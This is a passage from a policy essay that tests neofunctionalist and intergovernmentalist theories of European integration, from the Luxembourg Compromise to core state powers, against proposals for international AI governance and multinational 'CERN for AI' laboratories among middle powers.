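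However, the case doesn't show that states never pool their armies. A French government had proposed the plan, and four parliaments had agreed to it. Three of the four were in small countries, and the fourth, West Germany's, had no army to give up. France had a large army and was fighting in Indochina for most of the period. This fits Hoffmann's view of large powers, and it also suggests that states are more willing to pool their armies when they are more afraid.

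European governments then turned to the common market. *High Politics and European Integration* describes the defeat as a shock that sent the founders down the "low road" of economics, hoping that spillover would later bring them to high politics. The paper grants that integration went on to make considerable inroads into sovereignty, particularly after 1986, but concludes that the core "has not yet been broken into".

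### The empty chair

Under the Treaty of Rome, ministers would decide by majority from 1 January 1966 on subjects such as grain prices, trade agreements and movements of capital. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed twelve of the seventeen votes to pass. The other members had thirteen votes without France, so they could overrule France.

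In March 1965 the European Commission, under its German president Walter Hallstein, presented a package that fitted Haas's theory. It tied long-term money for the common farm policy to an independent income for the Community from import duties and a bigger say for the European Parliament over the Community's budget. France badly wanted the farm money but not the other two parts. Talks among the ministers broke down in the early hours of 1 July, and within days de Gaulle had recalled his representatives from Brussels.

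Van Middelaar argues that de Gaulle was looking for a rupture and used farm finance as a pretext. The French foreign minister later said that he and de Gaulle had discussed in advance how to benefit from the clash. In September de Gaulle said publicly that he was worried about majority voting, because the other member states could at any time use it to take away what France had won, including its gains in agriculture.

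The other five went on meeting. In October they signed a secret declaration that the treaty must not change, and showed it to the French. France's largest farmers' federation, which feared for its members' subsidies, then called on them to vote against de Gaulle in the December presidential election. Farmers made up about a fifth of the electorate. De Gaulle won only 44% in the first round, and before the second he signalled that France would come to talks.

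The result was the Luxembourg Compromise of 29 January 1966. All six states agreed that where very important interests were at stake, they would try to find a solution acceptable to everyone within a reasonable time. France added that in such cases discussion must continue until all agreed. The six recorded that they differed about what should happen if they could not reach agreement, and resumed their work. CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)* notes that the text left each state to judge which of its interests were vital. Governments later invoked the compromise over quite minor matters, and unanimity became normal practice. The Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's *The legacy of the Luxembourg Compromise, 1966–1986* describes a culture of vetoes that lasted two decades. The Single European Act, a treaty revision in force from 1987, did much to end it by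 extending majority voting.

Hoffmann had good reason to treat the crisis as a startling setback for Monnet's method. De Gaulle had complied with the tariff cuts and gained from the farm policy, but he balked at the step that would have let others overrule him. The boycott also shook Haas, who later withdrew a good part of his theory.

Yet some of the details favour Haas. An organised group with a stake in the common institutions turned on its own president and limited his options, much as neofunctionalism would predict. Van Middelaar argues that the Community came out stronger because it had shown that it could survive the absence of a founding member with its treaty intact. De Gaulle, by contrast, told his ministers that supranationalism had disappeared. Both were partly right, since the institutions survived but governments rarely used majority voting on anything that one of them called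 important.

De Gaulle's quarrel is also awkward for Hoffmann's argument because it was over farm money and voting rules, which ordinarily count as low politics.

### Money, and the moving line

Many European governments have given up their national currencies, which counts against the claim that states guard the core of their sovereignty. Ruggie and colleagues note that members had rejected a common currency several times as too intrusive before they agreed at Maastricht in 1991 to create one. The European Central Bank now sets interest rates for all the countries that use the euro, and none of their governments can give it orders. Scholars called the currency the "mother of all spillovers", and its arrival met surprisingly little resistance.

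Ruggie and colleagues also suggest that security worries, rather than preventing integration, may lead states that have already integrated a good deal to integrate further. When Germany reunified in 1990, its neighbours became anxious to bind it more firmly to Western Europe, and monetary union was one way to do so.

Intergovernmentalists can reply that heads of government made this choice, for reasons of state. Schimmelfennig (2012), in *Zwischen Neo- und Postfunktionalismus*, finds that intergovernmentalism best explains how governments designed the monetary union, but explains less once the euro crisis began. By then, interdependence and the common institutions were driving events, and spillover accounted for much of what happened. So momentum of the kind Haas described did appear in a core power of the state, though mainly after governments had transferred that power.

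The euro is a counterexample to the claim that states never hand over a core power, but it is a weaker answer to the point about irrecoverable losses. A badly run currency can hold back a country's growth for years, as happened in Greece, but it does not leave the country unable to defend itself. The euro's founders also limited the risk by keeping taxes and most spending under national control and forbidding the European Central Bank to finance governments. Britain, Denmark and Sweden kept their own currencies.

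A more basic difficulty is that the line between high and low politics moves. Coal and steel were materials of war in 1945 but ordinary goods ten years later. De Gaulle treated a voting rule that covered grain prices as a vital interest. Police work seems central to the state's monopoly of force, yet *Scratching the heart of the artichoke?* (Herschinger, Jachtenfuchs and Kraft-Kasack 2011) disputes the common view that international institutions in this field are weak.

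If governments decide what counts as vital, a defender of Hoffmann can always say that whatever they integrated must have been low politics, and no evidence could count against him. To avoid this, one has to define vital matters in advance, by the size of the possible loss and whether the loser could recover from it. By that test, a coal tariff is plainly low politics, the command of an army is plainly high politics, and a currency is somewhere between them. AI's place is disputed because the same systems can serve hospitals and armies.

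### What integration looks like near the core

Since about 2010, the most careful test of Hoffmann's claim has come from research on "core state powers". The German political scientists Philipp Genschel and Markus Jachtenfuchs use the term for coercive force, public finance and public administration, which a state can hardly exist without. They asked how far, and in what way, the European Union (EU) had moved into these fields.

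In *More integration, less federation*, Genschel and Jachtenfuchs (2015) find that the EU had gained considerable legal authority over core state powers. They scored its authority in each field from 0, for no coordination, to 5, for full centralisation. On average, decisions about core state powers had become about as supranational as decisions about the market had been in the 1990s. But the EU had acquired few soldiers, officials or funds of its own, and mostly made rules about how members used theirs.

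| Field | What the EU regulated by 2015 | What it had of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Money | What the central bank may do: it must put stable prices first and may not finance governments | A central bank with powers close to those of a state |
| Public budgets | Limits on national deficits and debt | A budget of about 1% of members' income; an emergency fund able to lend up to €500 billion |
| Defence | Targets for national forces and rules for buying weapons | No army; on average about 3,260 soldiers from national forces on missions abroad |
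| Administration | Duties on national officials to apply EU policies and help one another | About 56,000 staff in all its institutions |

Who has a stake helps explain this pattern. Business groups pushed for the common market, but nobody lobbies for a common diplomatic service, because there is no market in diplomacy. The people most affected are diplomats, officers and senior civil servants. Genschel and Jachtenfuchs argue that these officials tolerate common rules, which give them more to do, but resist common bodies that might replace them. When the EU set up its own diplomatic service, some national diplomats quietly tried to damage its reputation. Voters also matter more than in market integration, because a common fund raises the question of who pays, while a common rule looks the same for every country.

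Members also opted out far more often than in market policy. In 2015, nine of the 28 stayed outside the euro, and six participated only partially in common policies on justice and home affairs. When governments created common capacities, they often put them in new bodies outside the Commission, and they set up the emergency fund under a separate treaty.

Later work reaches a similar conclusion. Jachtenfuchs and Genschel (2018), in *From market integration to core state powers*, argue that demand for integration, including from spillover, is much the same for core state powers as for the market. Supply differs because one side's gain is more often another's loss, the task tends to need central money or force, and the public pays attention. They argue that these limits left the euro and open borders with incomplete arrangements that were vulnerable to crisis. Freudlsperger and Jachtenfuchs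 (2021), in *A member state like any other?*, argue that Germany has backed common European capacities only in existential crises, and then under the control of governments. Defence has changed least. *Who calls the shots?*, from the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS), still lists unanimity among ministers and full national control of defence resources as features of the field, despite far-reaching decisions since 2022.

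These findings partly contradict Hoffmann. He wrote that halfway arrangements must "either snowball or roll back", because nothing stable could exist between cooperation among states and a new state. Sixty years later the EU is still in between, and it has gone further into core powers than he expected. But the form this integration has taken fits his reasoning about vital losses quite well. A government that accepts rules for its own army keeps the army and can break the rules if it must, but if it had merged the army, it would have no force of its own to fall back on.

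### What the objection predicts for AI

Governments will accept common rules even in core matters, so the claim that states do not integrate high politics is too broad. A defensible version of the objection is that governments will resist giving others the final decision where one bad outcome could be ruinous and they could not recover on their own. Successful cooperation on lesser matters does little to weaken that resistance, and may strengthen it by making the next step in integration easier to see.

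Hoffmann wrote nothing about AI, but his argument suggests fairly clearly where states would cooperate on it and where they would resist. The United States and China could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how to test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, because neither agreement would let one country overrule the other. They would probably resist a common body that could stop a training run, decide who receives advanced chips or hold copies of the strongest models. Their resistance would probably begin before the body had any of these powers, as soon as officials could see that its work was leading toward them. Governments might therefore give a successful testing institute less access, whereas Haas would expect them to give it more.

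If the two powers did agree on limits, the European pattern suggests that each would keep its own laboratories and data centres, apply common rules to them through its own regulator, let the other side verify some of this, and keep the right to withdraw. A joint laboratory or an authority that decides by majority would probably come last, if at all. Countries without leading AI companies would favour strong institutions sooner because they have less to give up. This version of the objection would be wrong if Washington or Beijing accepted a binding outside decision about its own largest training runs because earlier technical cooperation had gone well.

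AI companies complicate the forecast because they are private firms with customers abroad, which gives AI a business lobby that diplomacy lacks. A company that sells in fifty countries would rather pass one safety test than fifty, so it might press its government for common standards, but it has much less reason to ask for a foreign veto over its next model.

The calculation about defence also assumed that a government loses nothing by staying out. Many people who want international control of AI deny this, because they think an unrestrained race could end in disaster. If a government puts the chance of disaster at 10%, with the same loss of 1,000, staying out has an expected value of −100, and the bargain, at −40.5, is the better choice. Hoffmann allowed for such a case, since he thought the six might have avoided their quarrels had their situation been more compelling. The defence treaty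 did lose support in France as the fear of war receded. But governments would then be acting on their estimate of the danger, and it is doubtful that years of work on common test formats would change that estimate much.

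## What the theory's founders said about its reach

Haas began to set limits on neofunctionalism five years before Hoffmann criticised it from outside, and Haas's students added more. They held that spillover was real but happened only among certain kinds of states, in certain circumstances. If they were right, the theory can explain Western Europe well and still give little reason to expect spillover from a global agreement on AI.

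### Three kinds of compromise

In *International Integration* (1961), Haas wrote that the nation-state was retreating in Europe but advancing in Africa and Asia. He asked whether methods developed in Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels would work in Accra, Bangkok and Cairo, or at the United Nations in New York. To compare these settings, he looked at how governments settle disputes and distinguished three kinds of compromise.

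The first kind of settlement is the lowest common denominator of ordinary diplomacy, where no government goes further than the least willing one. In the second, governments split the difference between their final positions, often with the help of a mediator or a group of experts. In the third, they upgrade their common interests by redefining the dispute, and the solution gives some agency a larger task.

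Suppose six governments are negotiating a cut in a 20% duty on machine tools. The most reluctant will go no lower than 18%, and the keenest wants to abolish the duty. The lowest common denominator is 18%, and splitting the difference gives about 9%. To upgrade their common interests, they might abolish the duty and set up a common fund to retrain workers in the reluctant government's country, where factories will close. That government would receive the money, and the common officials would gain a fund to run.

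Haas treated the third kind as the best sign of integration because only it gives the common institution more to do. By this measure, a long list of agreements may show no integration. For example, an AI standards body could publish tests for decades without further integration if it always adopted the weakest test any member would tolerate.

According to Rosamond, Haas thought governments could agree on more than the lowest common denominator if they delegated some authority to an institution whose mission was "inherently expansive". This helps only once governments are willing to delegate, which is the hardest step for rivals.

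Haas also named three background conditions: pluralism, a high level of economic development, and similar ideologies among the members. A developed economy gives steelmakers and unions specialised interests and much cross-border business. With similar ideologies, a Christian Democrat in Bonn can want much the same as one in Rome. Where these conditions are missing, delegates speak only for their governments and are likely to settle on the lowest common denominator.

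Haas concluded that integration was a "discontinuous process". Any integration in other regions would "obey impulses peculiar to" them, he wrote in a passage that Ruggie and colleagues quote, and would reveal no universal law. He did not rule out integration elsewhere, but he said that nobody could deduce from Europe how it would happen. Anyone who cites Europe as a precedent for AI would therefore need to show which impulses in AI might drive governments together.

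### Nine variables and a revised model

Three years later, Haas and Schmitter turned these remarks into a checklist of nine variables. They began *Economics and Differential Patterns of Political Integration* (1964) by asking whether economic integration automatically triggers political unity, and whether people must first see the economic union as a success. Their answer depended on the nine variables, which fall under three headings that Schmitter gives in *Three Neo-Functional Hypotheses About International Integration* (1969): background conditions, conditions at the time of initiation, and process conditions.

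| When it matters | Variable | What favours spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Before the union | Size of the members | Similar weight in the field they are integrating |
| Before the union | Rate of transactions | They already trade and deal with one another a good deal |
| Before the union | Pluralism | Organised groups are active in every member state |
| Before the union | Elite complementarity | Leading groups in different countries think alike |
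| At the start | Governments' purposes | They want the same things from the union |
| At the start | Powers of the union | The common institutions can act without asking each time |
| Once it is running | Style of decisions | Experts and officials settle most questions |
| Once it is running | Rate of transactions | Dealings among the members grow |
| Once it is running | Adaptability | Governments meet a crisis by finding new common solutions |

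Haas and Schmitter rated each variable high, mixed or low, and used the ratings to estimate how readily an economic union would turn political. The United States and China would score low on pluralism and elite complementarity, among other variables.

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had studied integration in East Africa, revised the model again in 1970. He separated the forces that drive integration from the conditions that determine their strength. He listed seven forces, which he called process mechanisms.

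| Mechanism | How it works |
|---|---|
| Functional linkage | One task fails without another, as with coal and freight rates |
| Rising transactions | Traffic grows until the common body needs more staff or stronger powers |
| Deliberate linkage | Politicians or officials tie separate subjects together in a package |
| Elite socialisation | Officials who work together for years come to see problems alike |
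| Regional groups | Companies and unions organise across borders |
| Shared identity | People feel that they belong together, which makes the union harder to oppose |
| Outside actors | Foreign governments, companies or other organisations help the union or obstruct it |

Four of Nye's conditions are structural. Members should have economies of roughly equal weight, elites with compatible values, pluralist societies, and governments able to adapt and respond. The other three concern perceptions. Members should believe they are sharing the benefits fairly and see their situation in the outside world similarly, and the visible costs should be low or easy to pass on to outsiders.

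Perceptions can change much faster than economies or constitutions. The European Defence Community lost support in France after Stalin died, though the six societies had hardly changed. For AI, this is perhaps the most encouraging part of the founders' work, because a bad accident could make two very different governments see the same danger. The condition about costs is discouraging, because a limit on training has large and obvious costs, while agreeing on definitions has almost none.

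Nye also expected that as a union advanced, more people would take part and debate would become more political. Gains and losses would shift among groups and countries. Leaving would seem less possible, and outsiders would force members to take common positions. Fear of leaving protects a union, but new losses for some groups or countries and more political debate can undo it.

Nye and Schmitter both excluded force. Nye thought the model unsuited to cases in which one partner's preferences decide the outcome, such as France's relations with Monaco or the nineteenth-century unification of Germany. Schmitter wrote that his version of the theory would be irrelevant if some members used physical coercion to make others comply. He also excluded movements driven by dogma or by an "all or nothing" strategy, since spillover needs at least one field that governments can separate from the rest and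 bargain over. One country might succeed in using its control of advanced chips to impose AI rules, but Nye's model would give no reason to expect that success.

These lists make the theory's claims more cautious but also harder to test. Nine variables with three values each allow 19,683 combinations, and there were only a handful of economic unions to compare. A scholar who knew how a union had turned out could probably score the variables to fit. Schmitter admitted that most of the concepts sum up many observations, and that unclear rules for combining them had plagued comparative research.

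Late in life, Haas gave a much shorter version. As Rosamond reports, he wrote in 2001 that the theory could explain new political communities only where economies were industrial, interest groups and parties were strong, and elites competed for power under constitutional rules that leaders and followers accepted. He said he had already explained this in 1968, and he counted Latin America's difficulties with integration as a successful prediction.

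### Forty years of labour conventions

Haas's only sustained study of integration at the global level, *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), examines the International Labour Organization (ILO). The ILO, founded in 1919, writes treaties on working conditions, called conventions, which each member state may ratify or ignore.

In their introduction to a new edition of *Beyond the nation state*, Ruggie and three co-authors (2008) explain why Haas chose to study the International Labour Organization (ILO). It had a long record, and it dealt with labour and capital, the forces most involved in European integration. Haas had planned to compare it with the Food and Agriculture Organization, but his son had persistent bronchitis in the Geneva winter, and the family went home before he could finish the research.

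The ILO was a favourable case by neofunctionalist standards. Each member state sends voting delegates from its government, employers and unions, so the interest groups that had to fight for a say in European decisions were part of the ILO from the beginning.

Haas asked whether the technical work of such bodies was leading towards a world in which nation-states would no longer be the highest authority. Ruggie sets out the steps Haas looked for. Somebody proposes a new goal, and new procedures draw national elites into the original project and neighbouring ones. The secretariat promotes the idea, monitors what governments do and obtains further commitments from them. Unions, companies and other groups then discover support nobody had planned for.

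To test the theory's predictions, Ernst Haas coded thousands of International Labour Organization (ILO) standards and examined more than forty years of conventions. Ruggie and colleagues report that the record "yielded few of the predicted consequences".

Haas concluded that the ILO had built up a meaningful body of labour law, and documented how it had encouraged a network of non-governmental organisations concerned with labour, in Europe and beyond. But it could not overcome the politics of its member governments. Governments, employers and workers from so many countries had no common ideology and few common interests, so the staff had little room to lead. After the Soviet Union rejoined in 1954, for example, Western employers disputed whether the manager of a state factory could represent employers. Members could agree only on what the political scientist Robert Cox called the "lowest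 common denominator of neutral technical services".

Ruggie and his co-authors now think the ILO was a less typical case than Haas supposed, and so a weaker guide to other global bodies, because of its unusual membership and its origins in the revolutionary period after the First World War. However, that membership should have made spillover more likely, so the ILO's poor result still counts against expecting spillover from an AI agency in which only governments vote. A better reason for caution about the comparison is that a member that ignored a labour convention, such as one on night work, harmed its own workers and perhaps its competitors, but did not put the rest of the world at risk.

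Haas warned against unqualified faith in international organisations. He stopped looking for integration at the global level and began to study looser kinds of cooperation. According to Ruggie and colleagues, he came to think that voluntary cooperation occurs where concern for welfare at home outweighs concern for national power, and where organised groups can make that concern for welfare felt. The first condition holds for AI in hospitals and schools, but if a government treats its best models as a source of military strength, the condition does not hold in the laboratories where limits would matter most.

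### Why Haas called the theory obsolescent

By the early 1970s the European Community seemed to have stalled. Haas, who had already turned to global questions, published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory* in 1975 and gave his reasons more briefly the next year in *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration*. He named three assumptions that governments' behaviour since 1968 no longer supported.

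The first was that integration ends in a definable set of institutions, such as a federation. By the 1970s the Community had overlapping courts, committees and summits that did not seem to be developing into a federation or any other definable form.

The second was that a member that must choose between its regional partners and outsiders will choose its partners. During the oil crisis that began in 1973, European governments put their own oil supplies first. In 1974 eight of the nine members, all but France, joined the American-backed International Energy Agency.

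The third was that governments decide by what Haas called disjointed incrementalism, taking small steps on one subject at a time with no overall plan. Spillover depends on governments deciding this way. Ministers agree to common freight rates without considering the long-term effects, and the consequences oblige them to take another step. Haas used the term turbulence for conditions like those of the 1970s, when energy, money, technology and the environment became so entangled that governments tried to consider them together, with poor information and shifting aims.

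Rosamond argues that readers have often misread Haas's 1975 work as declaring the theory dead. Haas did not deny that spillover had occurred in the 1950s, but he thought neofunctionalists had erred by not allowing for changes in what people want. A government that joined a common market to sell its cars may care more about cheap oil twenty years later, and the earlier pressures to integrate then no longer influence it.

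This adds a limit that the earlier checklists lacked. Pluralist, industrial and friendly countries may still gradually stop meeting the conditions for spillover, even after years of success. The third assumption is a problem for AI plans from the start, because governments already discuss advanced AI together with chips, electricity, trade and defence. They would find it hard to take an innocent technical step without asking where it leads.

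Ruggie and colleagues remark that once the theory's founder had declared it obsolescent, hardly anyone else could take it seriously. Of the ten scholars who contributed to the major 1971 book on regional integration, only one was still writing on the subject ten years later.

### The revival and the last revision

Few scholars had expected integration to resume, but in 1986 the member states signed the Single European Act, which committed them to complete a single market by the end of 1992. The political scientist Emanuel Adler later wrote that Haas had been "wrong about being wrong", and several European scholars returned to neofunctionalism to explain the Commission's role under its president, Jacques Delors.

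The revival of neofunctionalism restored some of the theory's standing in Europe but did not extend its reach. Rosamond points out that the old objection remained, since spillover still seemed to happen only in Europe. Nye had suggested in 1971 that neofunctionalists had found a real phenomenon peculiar to one case.

By 2005, Ruggie and colleagues, two of whom were former students of Haas, doubted that spillover had much further to go even in Europe. The European Union was already involved in nearly every field of policy, which left few new tasks to spread to. Its twenty-five members were too varied for a package with something for everyone. The designers of the European Central Bank had carefully kept it apart from the Commission and organised interests so that it would not generate the usual new demands. Voters had also begun to notice integration. Niemann and Schmitter record that neofunctionalists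 had disagreed over whether spillover needed public controversy or had to avoid it. Schmitter concluded that controversy arrived late and did integration more harm than good.

Haas returned to the subject once more in a new introduction to *The Uniting of Europe*, finished a few weeks before he died in 2003 and published in 2004. He kept the idea that people pursue their interests by calculation, but now stressed that values shape those interests, and that people whose plans fail may rethink their values, redefine what they want and choose other means. He linked this to constructivism, the view that what states want depends partly on ideas and on their dealings with one another.

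The revised theory better explains the 1970s, when governments' aims changed. It also seems easier to apply outside Europe's original industries, because nuclear physicists or AI researchers can learn from one another as well as steelmakers can. Yet Haas still wrote that people choose from the means which "the prevailing democratic order" makes available, so he kept the democratic condition, which is the most problematic one for a bargain with China. A drawback of the revision is that the theory rules out less than it did in 1958 if interests can shift in any direction. The political scientist Walter Mattli, who has reviewed Haas's thinking about regions outside Europe, holds that several of Haas's insights apply well elsewhere but that some of the later theorising suffers from "methodological infelicities".

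### How long to wait

The theory has no time scale. Ruggie and colleagues say that Haas left open how long the links between tasks would take to have an effect, how long groups would need to organise across borders, and how soon officials would propose new powers for themselves. They blame careless readers for assuming that spillovers would follow one another quickly and for declaring the theory disproved each time European integration paused.

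This defence is only partly fair, because Haas did give a deadline in 1958. He expected a political community to form before the Treaty of Rome's transition period ended, but none had formed when it ended in December 1969. The versions of the forecast without a date are harder to refute because they are less specific.

Haas never estimated how often a technical body gains real authority when conditions are right, so his critics could treat the stagnation before 1986 as failure, while his defenders could later call it a delay. If the chance is 10% a year, the chance that nothing happens in twenty years is about 12% (0.9 to the power of twenty), and in forty years it is under 2%. A scholar who believed in that rate would have had good reason for doubt by the early 1980s. If the chance is 1% a year, the chance that nothing happens is about 82% over twenty years and 67% over forty, so two decades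 without much progress would be expected.

Schmitter replied that his own version can be proved wrong without a deadline, because it specifies an order of events. Tensions must come first, and governments must respond to them. The theory would be wrong if a common institution gained powers with no earlier rise in tension, or if tensions rose and governments neither compensated the losers nor looked for another course. The first test does work without a deadline, but the second still needs one, since a government that has not responded this year may do so next year.

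Comparing regions instead of waiting is the most promising way to test the founders' position. If the conditions matter, regions that meet them should integrate more over any given period than regions that do not. The test depends on scoring the conditions before looking at the results.

Haas might not have accepted either test. He always insisted that neofunctionalism was not a theory, and Ruggie and colleagues describe his doubts about testing general laws of politics at all. Haas said that the best use of one of his later classifications was "to make people pause and think". Rosamond instead reads him as a social scientist committed to clear variables and falsifiable hypotheses. The early work supports Rosamond's reading, since Haas would have had little reason to code forty years of labour conventions if the results could not count against his claims.

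The theory's lack of a time scale is a practical problem for AI governance as well as a scholarly one. Six years separated the coal and steel treaty from the Treaty of Rome, but another twenty-nine passed before the Single European Act. Someone who proposes common testing standards as a first step towards limits on dangerous systems is relying on the limits being in place before the systems are built, and nothing Haas or his students wrote helps predict whether moving from standards to limits would take six years or thirty.

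## The case for integrating allies and middle powers only

Haas and his students held that spillover needs industrial, pluralist countries with similar outlooks. If they are right, governments could start with such countries and leave out the United States and China, at least at first. France, Canada and Japan meet most of the conditions Haas and his students set. On this view, the European model suits AI well enough if the participating countries resemble Europe's.

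Several groups have designed institutions that such countries might build. They usually model these on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954 and kept out of military research, or on Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with American firms. The groups argue from scale and sovereignty more than from integration theory, so their plans resemble Haas's ideas but are not based on them. Most also want to begin with a joint laboratory or company. Rivals would probably take that step last, but the groups hope that friendly countries can take it first, as the six began with coal and steel.

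### Four designs

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and computing power but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. They point out that training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. They project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028. If ten countries split that equally, each would pay about $660 million and could then run the model at home for its own users.

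The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, which asks for €35 billion over three years in *CERN for AI*. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) then worked out how the institution would run in *Building CERN for AI*. Each member would send one political representative to the board. A country's votes would depend partly on its investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, so members would pool some of their control. They would delegate daily work to an executive director. Full members could use the most sensitive models, while partial members would get cloud products and low-risk research. The board could suspend or expel a member that passed technology to outsiders.

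In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) propose a company instead. Each country would contribute a national laboratory or firm, such as France's Mistral or Japan's RIKEN. The company would do the expensive early training and sell one product, and the national bodies would adapt it to local languages and run it. Airbus divides its work similarly, with wings from Britain and tail sections from Spain.

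In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, describes a coalition with a different membership, a small group of companies and countries that would grow as members matched each other's commitments. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would do the same, and the first would then go to 3%. Some promises would take effect only once enough others had signed. The coalition would first secure chips and data centres against theft, then work on safety, and only then build stronger models together.

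| Design | Members | Money | Control | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Bridge powers, not listed | No total; members give cash, computing power, data or staff | Member states oversee leaders who have operational freedom | As little foreign-owned computing power as possible |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | EU countries and close partners such as Norway, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres | Board of national representatives with partly weighted votes | Access depends on the level of membership |
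| Tan and colleagues | Ten named countries, from Canada to South Korea, and others; a start with two to four laboratories | No total; about $150,000 of computing time for a first product | Commercial leadership, no permanent national quotas | Each country runs its version in local data centres |
| Brundage | The United States and its allies early, China before long, eventually everyone | No total; contributions rise in steps | Wider consent for riskier decisions | Protection against theft comes first |

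Brundage's plan comes closest to the sequence Haas described, because it begins with a limited technical task, chip security, and ends with joint control of the strongest AI systems. But Brundage states that goal at the start, so governments would know from the first meeting what they might later have to give up.

### Why these countries might integrate

Abecassis and colleagues argue for integrating allies and middle powers mainly because these countries share a dependence on foreign AI. A country without its own advanced models can buy American or Chinese ones and risk the supplier raising the price, copying its data or cutting it off, or it can hold back and fall behind. Leicht (2026) gives an example in *The Moonshot*. By his account, the American government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, over a domestic cybersecurity worry, and allied countries lost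 access although nobody in Washington had been thinking about them.

Haas thought integration could rest on this sort of interest, but each government could also pursue it alone by seeking a better deal from Washington. Leicht, who follows AI policy in these countries closely, thinks that secure access deals remain their best option for now. A joint laboratory would also leave these countries partly dependent on the United States. Abecassis and colleagues concede that their plan assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of which American companies sell.

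The second reason is that the likely members have similar institutions and already work together, so the officials and researchers who would run a joint laboratory have had some practice. Petropoulos and colleagues would consider making democracy, human rights and the rule of law conditions of membership. Canada, Britain and Switzerland take part in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. In October 2026 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, confirmed that Canada was joining EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputer network, according to TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026). Canada also has an AI alliance with Germany, which Hogg (2026), in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*, treats as a model for middle powers.

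Third, no single member would dominate. France, West Germany and Italy had equal votes in the Economic Community, and a group that included Germany, Britain, Japan and Canada would have a similar balance. The group could lose that balance if votes depended on funding. If votes were strictly proportional to funding and major decisions needed a two-thirds majority, a country that paid 34% of the costs could block any of them alone. Brundage's coalition would lack this balance from the start because he wants the United States to lead it.

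### How far behind they are

In October 2025, the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100s, a standard AI chip, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by Abecassis and colleagues. China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them, about 7% of the American total. Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and Chinese companies nearly $100 billion. The Centre for Future Generations' €35 billion comes to less than €12 billion a year, about 4% of the expected American spending.

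Abecassis and colleagues reply that a partnership need not match total American capacity, because much of that capacity serves customers and the partnership would mainly need enough to train models. They project that the largest single cluster of chips will cost about $21 billion in 2028, which a group of rich countries could afford. They also hope to attract researchers, since 87 of the 100 most-cited in the field come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the bridge powers' prospects, because it includes people who left for American companies and may be happy there. The cost projections are also uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues expected the largest training run of 2026 to cost about $1.1 billion, but note that Anthropic's chief executive had forecast $5–10 billion.

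Leicht thinks the cost of a final training run is a misleading guide to the cost of matching a leading American laboratory. A developer also needs computing power for failed experiments and for the AI agents that write much of its code. He estimates that parity would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| What the money buys | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
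| Cheaper electricity, payments to host regions and other measures to keep voters on side | $80 billion |
| Some 3,000 staff, including about 150 senior researchers | $65 billion |
| Existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented and requisitioned computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and improvements to the grid | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

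Leicht says his figures for chips and data centres could be far off, but he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. His project would cost $125 billion a year, roughly ten times as much as the Brussels plan.

Leicht also argues that a cheaper version would be pointless. If Washington withholds the best models, a laboratory that trails them by some months will not protect anyone and will struggle even to see what it should copy. If Washington keeps selling them, importing is cheaper. This division seems too sharp, because access can be partial. A government might buy American models for its tax office and still want a weaker one of its own for defence planning, and Leicht grants that a trailing developer has uses of this kind. Abecassis and colleagues add that a partnership that failed to reach the frontier would still leave its members with trained people, data and infrastructure.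 Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets these countries the more modest aim of preserving some technological choice together.

### What Europe has started, and what made CERN work

On 2 December 2026, the French presidency announced EFAI, a public-private effort to advance European AI research (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). Seven European countries back the new non-profit laboratory, and companies have promised €800 million over five years alongside public computing time, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the opening in the second quarter of 2027. Leicht reports that Anthropic alone pays $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster of chips, so the laboratory's initial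 funding would cover about a month of that rent.

Other European projects are running late. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, to deliver over 100,000 chips each by 2027. The EU did not open its call for seven of them until 30 July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Ambitions are still rising, though. Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026) describes an expert strategy under which Europe would hold 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, three times the EU's share in 2025.

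The European Commission has described some of its projects as similar to a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens, who help lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, call this playing with words. In their view, CERN succeeded because of six features that the Commission's projects lack:

- A treaty among governments gives it legitimacy.
- It takes only public money, and no company, country or outside body controls it.
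- Each member appoints both a scientist and a political delegate to its council.
- The treaty secures large, steady funding for decades.
- People and equipment are in one place.
- Visiting scientists take what they learn back to their own countries.

Hoos also signed the *Blueprint*, so this criticism comes from someone who wants a bolder project. The list also counts against other plans that use CERN's name. Petropoulos and colleagues reject a treaty because negotiating one would take too long, and propose an EU public-private body that accepts company money. They cite EuroHPC, which began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. Tan and colleagues object to the CERN model itself, because they think a research consortium has the wrong incentives to make a product that people will use, which matters less in particle physics, where there are no customers.

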